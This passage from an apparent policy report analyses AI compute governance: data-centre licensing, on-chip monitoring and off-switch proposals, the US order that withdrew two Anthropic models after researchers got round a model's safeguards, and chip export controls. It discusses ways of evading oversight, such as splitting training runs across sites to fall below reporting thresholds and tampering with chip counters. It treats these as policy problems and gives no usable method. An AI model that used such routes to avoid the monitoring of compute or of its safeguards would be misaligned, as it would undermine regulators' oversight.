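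The industry has responded with the same threat as in the relocation example. In Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026), Reynir Johannesson of the trade association Norsk datasenterindustri warns that companies will build in other countries if the rules hit them badly. Johannesson speaks for companies that want lighter rules, and the long queue suggests that Norway could lose many applicants and still fill its grid, though people in the industry told Fafo that they expect only about a third of the requested capacity to be realistic. If Norway introduces the licences, it could attach conditions about AI training to them, but how demanding those could be would depend on how readily companies would build elsewhere.

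Elsewhere, too, many of the duties on data centres concern energy and security. The EU requires sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as electricity use and data traffic. Sands' *Data Centre Regulation*, a law firm's overview, describes energy rules in Denmark, and both energy rules and security duties in Germany.

The United States used to have reporting rules aimed at AI itself. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training above a set amount of compute. It also required reports on the largest clusters, those capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Cloud companies had to verify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still places duties on developers of large models, but these apply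 because the models are offered in the EU market, wherever they were trained. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

None of these rules makes training conditional on an audit, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues give no example of a state that does so.

### Splitting a run across sites

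A developer that wants to avoid a state's rules without leaving the country could split a training run across several providers. The chips in a run normally exchange results constantly, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less. According to Ansari, startups have used these methods to pretrain models of up to 10 billion parameters with chips on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. When a run is split, each provider sees only a modest job, which may fall below the reporting threshold, and software that recognises training becomes less accurate.

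The main reply is to count compute by customer instead of by site. Heim and colleagues want all providers to report in a standard form, so that a regulator can add up what one developer uses. A split run also still needs chips and electricity. If the developer in the earlier calculation divided its 10,000 H100s among 20 sites, each site would have 500 chips and draw about 0.7 megawatts, at around 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the servers and cooling. That is enough to put even an in-house data centre on Norway's register. A model with 10 billion parameters is also far smaller than a frontier model, although the methods are improving quickly.

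Governments can add up the pieces of a distributed training run only if the sites are in one country or in countries that share their records. If a run is split evenly across 20 sites in 20 countries, each government has authority over a twentieth of it, and the developer can easily replace any site where it runs into trouble. Distributed training therefore weakens a host country acting alone much more than a group of host countries acting together.

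### Checks built into the chips

Some researchers want to put the checks inside the accelerator, so that a regulator doesn't have to trust the operator or the customer. Ansari's readiness ratings from April 2026 vary widely across these proposals.

| Check | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip answers a coded message from a known server, and the time it takes limits how far away it can be | Near-term, if done in software |
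| Metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research and development |
| Attestation | A protected part of the chip confirms facts about the job without revealing the model or data | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch | The chip stops unless it regularly receives a new licence | Needs research and development |
| Network limits | The chip communicates quickly only with an approved group of chips | Speculative |
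| Joint approval | Training starts only after several parties, such as governments, sign electronically | Speculative |

Some of the hardware needed to monitor AI chips already exists. The H100 has counters for its operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. It also has a protected area that can confirm what software is running. Ansari reports that this kind of protection did not yet work for jobs that use several GPUs at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. The most detailed off-switch design would spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.

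One objection is that the owner physically has the chip and can spend years trying to defeat the check. Ansari replies that the check doesn't have to be unbreakable. It may be enough for inspectors to see when someone has tampered with it, as with the seals and inspections used for nuclear material. That answer is reasonable for chips inspectors can visit, but it doesn't help with chips they can't find.

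Time is a harder problem. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work had begun in April 2026, it would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034, and older chips would still run without it. By then more companies may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get all of them to take part.

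Most host states import their chips and can't add circuits to them. If those chips had on-chip controls, the designer, and any government that can give the designer orders, would decide what the chip checks and who can disable it. Another state could therefore gain the power to disable chips in the host's own data centres. Ansari considers this political objection the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely. Some designs would require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would share that authority.

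### Countries with no AI compute

According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, rich countries without AI compute can either use diplomatic influence over the countries that host training hardware or pay for government-owned machines. But many public projects are too small to rival the cloud companies, and some run on those companies' infrastructure. A country with cheap power may also attract private investment. Norway had no GPU regions in the October 2023 census. By August 2026, Fafo could name AI data centres there, and the country's problem was a shortage of grid capacity.

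According to the 2024 paper, poorer countries have few prospects of influencing AI through compute. They could still make demands as buyers. The Norwegian Government wants public bodies to set security requirements when they buy data-centre services, and a government with no data centres can write terms like these into its contracts with foreign providers. But the terms cover only what the government buys, and a small customer may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

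International schemes could give these countries a say that doesn't depend on owning hardware. Sastry and colleagues list several possible measures, including an international registry of AI chips and a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. A country with no AI chips could have a vote in such a system, but only if the states that have them agreed to share control.

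## How a company's home state reaches beyond its borders

A government can regulate a data centre on foreign soil if one of its own companies runs it. Ireland has territorial jurisdiction over Microsoft's data centre in Dublin, while the United States has nationality jurisdiction over Microsoft itself. International law accepts both, so the two governments can give Microsoft lawful orders that contradict each other.

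Nationality jurisdiction lets a state make rules for what its companies do abroad, but the state may not send its police into another country to enforce them. Instead it pressures the company at home by fining it, prosecuting its managers or withdrawing its licences, and the company's own staff carry out the order. Cloud companies can easily carry out such orders because they run their data centres remotely and can close an account in Dublin from an office near Seattle. Ireland can also fine the company or ask a court to keep a service running. If neither government backs down, the company will probably obey the one that can harm it more. For the big American cloud companies, that is usually the US government, since their headquarters, senior staff and most of their machines are in the United States.

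A local subsidiary gives little protection from the parent company's home state. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary is legally an Irish company, but its American parent controls it, and an American court can order the parent to use that control.

### What cloud companies owe their home governments

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails that it stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. It requires cloud and communications companies subject to US law to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Prosecutors still need a warrant or a similar legal order, which the company can contest in court.

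Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data generally has no legal force unless it is based on an international agreement. An American company ordered by a US court to hand over personal data stored in Frankfurt may therefore have to break either American or European law. The CLOUD Act allows governments to sign agreements that reduce such conflicts, and Britain and Australia were the first to do so.

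China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broad and vague. It obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and it makes no exception for data held abroad. Chinese officials deny that it forces companies to spy in other countries, but outsiders can't easily check what the government asks companies for.

These laws let a home state see what customers store, but not decide what a developer may train. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could also keep records of AI work for their home governments, check whether AI companies keep their promises about compute, and enforce regulations. Export controls mostly affect chips that a country has yet to receive, whereas rules for operators could also cover chips already running abroad. Washington could, for example, require American cloud companies to report very large training runs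 in all their data centres, including those in Europe and Asia. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate such requirements with the host states.

A strong host state can also keep foreign operators out. The Chinese company 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure cloud service in China, so the US government has much less power over Azure's data centres there than over those in Ireland.

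### How much compute American law could reach

To find out how often a host state's data centres have foreign operators, Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries outside the United States. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects", then read the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves. They searched by hand where Perplexity found nothing clear. When they stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

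They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They used investment as a rough measure of computing power because few projects disclosed how many chips they had.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
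| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these tend to be large and account for almost half of the investment. Their share is higher still for AI, where a host state might most want control. By investment, American companies were the only known operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only known operators in eight.

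Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They take a figure of 54% for the share inside the United States from the market research company Synergy, and add the American-run part of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

For AI data centres they replace 0.48 with 0.56 and get 80%. Both calculations treat every project without a known operator as beyond American reach. Where the operator is known, American companies account for 75% of the investment. If the unknown projects followed the same pattern, the result would be much higher:

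0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.885

The true figure is probably between 76% and 88.5%, if the other inputs are right. Journalists are likely to mention Amazon or Microsoft when one of them runs a project, so projects with no named operator are probably less likely than the rest to be run by American companies. The dataset also covers China poorly, and American companies operate little there.

The 54% is the weaker input for a question about AI because Synergy counted the capacity of very large data centres of all kinds. The customs data discussed earlier put 72% of AI computing power in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If American companies run 56% of the AI compute in the remaining countries and none in China, the US government could reach 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 82%, of the world's AI compute. Company nationality therefore adds only about ten percentage points to the 72%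 within reach through territory. It matters far more to the remaining countries, because it could put over half of their AI compute within reach of a foreign government.

Richardson and colleagues slightly overstate foreign control in their summary. They write that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment outside the United States, apparently by adding the American 48% and the Chinese 5%. But that 5% includes Chinese companies in China, where they are not foreign. Chinese companies operating elsewhere account for only about 1%, so the foreign share should be about 49%.

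Their search method may also have affected the results. They asked Perplexity about "partnerships with large companies", which could have brought up more American cloud companies than a neutral question would. Asking about sovereign projects could have had the opposite effect, by favouring those that governments present as national. The list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents space to customers who bring their own machines. A government that can give orders to Equinix can have the power or network connection cut off, but it may learn little about the computing done there.

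The US government already considers the nationality of data-centre companies in its chip controls. A November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts some buyers with an American parent company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The prosecutor's email and the "sovereign cloud"

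In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. American companies generally may not provide services to people under US sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider. Many European politicians concluded that an American president could disable an institution in the Netherlands.

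Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court, but confirmed that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, the sanctioned official. The dispute is mainly about whether the company or the court disconnected him. In either case, an official in The Hague lost an American service after an American decision, regardless of where the servers were. But disconnecting one account is very different from shutting down the whole court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

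Cloud companies responded to such fears with "sovereign cloud" products. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has its own European management and staff and is separate from the company's other regions, but Amazon still owns it. With other products, a different company operates the service. In France, Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's cloud services, and S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, sells Google's.

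How much these products help depends on which American power a customer is worried about. A customer can protect stored data from a CLOUD Act order by encrypting it and keeping the only key, so the operator has nothing readable to hand over. This is harder for AI, because a machine normally has to decrypt a model and its data to run the model. Anton Carniaux, a manager at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that the company couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

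Encryption can't keep a service running if the operator has to stop it. A European owner helps more, because the US government can't simply order Orange or Thales to close an account. But it could still order Microsoft or Google to stop sending software updates, and the service would gradually become less secure. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. Neither promise has been tested by an actual order.

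### The order of 12 June 2026

The home state of an AI developer can withdraw a model without physical access to the computers that run it. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

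Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells it compute, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on 11 June. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A person close to the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

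Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users of an online model register with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect location check would not have identified a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

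Anthropic and the government disagree about what led to the order. On the day it arrived, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any trick. Over the following weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and had issued the order reluctantly after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

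The order reached foreign users through two American companies. Anthropic asked Amazon, which offered the models through its cloud, to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reports. The request applied regardless of which country a data centre was in. Amazon's machines and Anthropic's other models kept working, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

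On 26 June, Washington allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Washington lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised in return to give the US government early access to test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to report significant ways around its safeguards and to give the government a large amount of compute for testing and research. Anthropic had also trained a stricter filter for Fable 5 that sometimes blocked harmless requests. The filter applied in every country, so a dispute between the US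 government and an American company changed the product for users abroad.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. In early July, the US government was still deciding which NATO members could use the most cyber-capable models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only in September (Euronews, 2026, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*).

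### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information that leave a country. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would need. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

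*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might claim to control. The model's parameters fit export controls best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the parameters would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. A model's answers could also count as controlled technology if they help someone make a cyberweapon, though most don't. The hardest claim to defend is that any use of the model from abroad is an export. The United States hasn't traditionally applied export controls to foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

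After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found further problems. One provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied worldwide. For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. But the department had earlier decided that the possibility of access alone is not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

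Commerce could reply that users can copy much of what a model can do through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished computer programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out their source code.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the US government lifted the controls a week later. The order's weak legal basis made no practical difference during the 18 days the controls were in force. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. A company that needs government contracts and is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, has good reasons to comply with an order before disputing it. Courts could still limit what the government may do in future, and Congress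 could give it clearer powers.

### The limits on OpenAI

In late June, without any formal order, Washington asked another developer, OpenAI, to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including "global partners", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

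Government testers examined the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July. The restriction had applied to most Americans as well as foreigners, and nobody had to decide whether using a model counts as an export. OpenAI's cooperation shows that a home state may not need strong legal powers if its developers depend on its goodwill. According to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. Foreign governments therefore can't know exactly what would lead Washington to restrict the next model.

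### How Europe reacted

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raise serious security concerns, but argued that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

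Politicians in several countries called for more European AI. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a tool they were using. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, contrasts these demands with plans the European Commission had published nine days before the order. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. The rest would remain open to all suppliers, so American operators could end up with much of the new capacity.

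Some European researchers wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought that Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. But a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the company was obeying its government. Europe would need a promise from Washington. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, a senior Commission official went to Washington to sign the EU's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The official mainly asked for guaranteed access to chips and models, but returned without it.

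Reiners nevertheless thinks that Europeans exaggerate the danger. On this view, the June order was a hasty response to a security problem with the only legal tool available, not an attempt to coerce allies. Washington would harm its own most profitable companies if it cut off their services to Europe, and it has less damaging ways to pressure allies. This is good reason to think a long, general cut-off is unlikely. But Europeans lost access without warning in June, even though nobody seems to have intended to punish them. A hospital that depends on a model needs it to keep working whatever the reason for the order.

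Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that by acting alone, the United States could gain leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to depend less on American AI later. But the allies would need years to build alternatives, and the United States would keep its leverage until then.

### What local data centres would have changed

The June order is strong evidence against the simple claim that hosting compute protects a country's independence. Britain and several EU countries had American cloud regions with accelerators, yet they lost access to the models at the same time as countries with no accelerators. The accelerators could not help because the host countries had no right to run Fable 5 without Anthropic's permission.

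Who can stop a service depends on both its operator and its developer. One example is a data centre in France, assuming the US government gives orders to American companies and they obey.

| Operator of the data centre | Developer of the model | What Washington could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | The model and the computing service |
| Amazon | Mistral, a French developer | The computing service |
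| French company | Anthropic | The model |
| French company | Mistral | Neither directly |

Even in the last case, Washington could restrict the sale of new American chips. The French government could try to keep the American services running. If a copy of Anthropic's model were on an Amazon server near Paris, hosting would give France a real advantage, because a French court could order Amazon not to delete it. But Amazon would then face contradictory orders from two governments, and Anthropic could refuse to maintain or update the model. Developers would also probably keep their next models out of a country that had seized one.

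A developer will also find it much harder to escape its home state's rules than a host state's. In the earlier example, a developer could avoid a host's audit by renting chips in another country. To escape its home state's rules, it would have to move its headquarters and much of its staff. If a US developer also tried to send its best model's parameters abroad, that would be the kind of export the US government has the clearest authority to stop. A home state can therefore impose stricter rules than a host state can.

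Defenders of the 2024 claim can reply that the order covered only two models. Local data centres could still have run everything else, including Mistral's models and open-weight ones that no developer can withdraw. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, took this view three days after the order. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) argues that Europe needs enough compute to develop its own alternatives, and that this compute must not go solely to American companies. A country with accelerators but no frontier developer can at least switch to a weaker model, whereas one without either has to rely on others for both computing power and models.

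The reply is right about a broader cut-off, but local compute made little difference in June. Users who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model the order did not affect, even from a country with no accelerators. Local hardware would have mattered if the US government had also cut off Anthropic's other models, or American cloud services. In that case, the American-run data centres in Europe would have been little use as a fallback, and Europe would have had to rely on the much smaller capacity run by its own companies and governments.

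## How chip suppliers decide who may have compute

Europe's own cloud companies can keep their data centres running whatever Washington tells Amazon or Microsoft, but they depend heavily on Nvidia's chips and will need newer ones within a few years. A supplier state can therefore limit another country's compute by withholding chips. The United States does this far more than any other state.

### The steps in making an AI chip

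Nvidia engineers in California design the H200 chip with software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC builds the chip in Taiwan on discs of silicon, using ASML lithography machines to print the finest patterns and American and Japanese machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of material. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough to avoid idle time. TSMC packages the processor and memory together, and manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the packaged chips into servers.

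Some of these steps are much harder to replace than others. Many countries can assemble servers, so a state that refused to assemble them would mostly lose business to its neighbours. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A chipmaker without them can expose each layer several times with an older machine, as China's SMIC does, but that is slower and spoils more chips.

Liu and Turobov's Cambridge study of November 2026 separates headquarters from production, which helps to show what governments can interrupt the supply of Nvidia's chips. Taiwan could stop the chips from leaving the factory, and the United States can forbid Nvidia to accept an order. Neither government needs a data centre to do this. Counting a country's positions in the supply chain doesn't measure this power, though, because a monopoly and a business with many rivals each count as one position.

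Governments seem to think more about hosting than about supply. In the 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov reviewed, roughly a third of all references concern four of the chain's 137 elements, one of which is hosting jurisdiction and data governance. The documents don't mention a third of the elements.

### How an American licence reaches a factory in Taiwan

The US government claims authority over TSMC's sale of an AI chip from Taiwan to Malaysia, even though the chip never enters the United States. It does so under its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreigners make with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences for such sales.

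1. Is the chip a direct product of American technology or software, or does it come from a plant whose major equipment is? For advanced chips the answer is practically always yes.
2. Is the chip powerful enough to fall under the controls?
3. Do the controls cover the destination, the buyer or the buyer's parent company? If so, the seller needs an American licence, even if the seller is not American.

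In 2020 the United States used a version of this rule against Huawei, a Chinese company that designed its own chips and paid TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The United States could block the sales because TSMC's factory used American machines and software. TSMC obeys such orders because the United States could otherwise cut it off from tools, software and spare parts.

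BIS extended this approach to chipmaking tools in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It exempted tools exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had their own controls. Countries that cooperated therefore kept their own licensing systems, while the others were subject to American licensing.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in their 2019 article of the same name. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains from using the same ones. A state with authority over a hub can learn from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or stop others from using it (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if it also has laws and agencies that can make use of the hub. Their main examples were the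 internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

Chip licensing lets the US Bureau of Industry and Security refuse a sale, and it requires licence applicants to tell the bureau who will use the chips.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sending powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to China |
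| October 2023 | More chips, and Chinese companies' operations in other countries |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made tools |
| January 2025 | Worldwide country tiers for AI chips |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the tiers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates |
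| November 2026 | Formal end of the tiers, licences for five more countries and limits on remote use |

The October 2022 controls also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, which extended Washington's use of its jurisdiction from goods to people. The chip limits were easy to design around because they covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia responded with the H20, which did arithmetic slowly enough to fall below the new limits.

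BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

The January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have explicitly based access to compute on political choice. It put 18 close partners, including the Netherlands and Taiwan, in a top tier with almost unrestricted access, and put China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes in the bottom tier. Most of the rest, including the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Switzerland, got a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though trusted companies had ways to exceed it.

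Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, as *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. For the next 18 months, most countries could buy American AI chips without a licence. The main exceptions were three groups of countries that Washington treats as security or weapons risks, and Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS repeated the restriction on Chinese-headquartered companies in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

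Washington meanwhile became more willing to allow chip sales to China itself. Before 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export H200 chips there with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful.

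To export these chips to China, the seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and may send China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must check its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other places. The US government also put a 25% tariff on such chips as they pass through the United States, so it takes a share of the sales.

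Oddly, under the policy a Chinese company may get a licence for H200s in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes denial if the same company wants them in Kuala Lumpur.

The November 2026 rule covers the use of chips as well as their shipment. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. The rule exempts some recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

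The American rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, which draw roughly one megawatt. Running at 40% of full speed, those chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The American rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The administration was divided over foreign chip sales, according to CNN reporting cited in ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). A country that depends on American chips also depends on the outcome of such disputes in Washington.

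### What the controls have done to Chinese compute

The customs-based estimate is that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power. One would expect this gap from controls that block the best chips and let weaker ones through.

A rough calculation suggests a larger effect. Nvidia has said that China once made up 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's chips supply about 60% of the world's AI compute, so if China had kept that share of sales, it would have 12 to 15% of the world total from Nvidia alone. China now has about 10% from all sources, including its own factories. But American cloud companies greatly increased their spending after 2022, so China's share might have fallen even without the controls. The controls have probably reduced Chinese compute, but nobody has measured well by how much.

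Smuggling has offset part of the loss, and may account for about a third of China's compute. Since 2024, the US Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion to China. Chinese companies can also get round the controls by renting chips abroad, which isn't counted in China's share of compute. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

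China can also order or make its own chips. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found silicon from TSMC, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. BIS responded with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives factories fewer ways to show this.

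A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each does about 80% as much arithmetic as an H100, so the planned chips would equal about 480,000 H100s. China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, China would need to add another 4.6 million in 2026 to keep its share, and Huawei's plan would cover about a tenth of that. Other Chinese chipmakers would add to the total, but Huawei may also make fewer chips than it plans.

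The US government has also tried to limit the use of Ascend chips. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using some of them could break US export controls and lead to fines or imprisonment.

By late 2026 Beijing was also keeping American chips out. House of Representatives records show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the third quarter. It has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), and Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports of the H200s stored in Hong Kong. Beijing probably wants to protect demand for Chinese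 chips and avoid depending on a supplier that has cut it off before. The United States can't gain much by threatening to withhold chips that China has decided not to buy.

### The United Arab Emirates: chips and their conditions

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a good test of whether hosting compute brings power, because it set out to host far more than other countries of its size. In May 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first large part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The US government agreed in outline to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Reuters reported at the time that the figure could be 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

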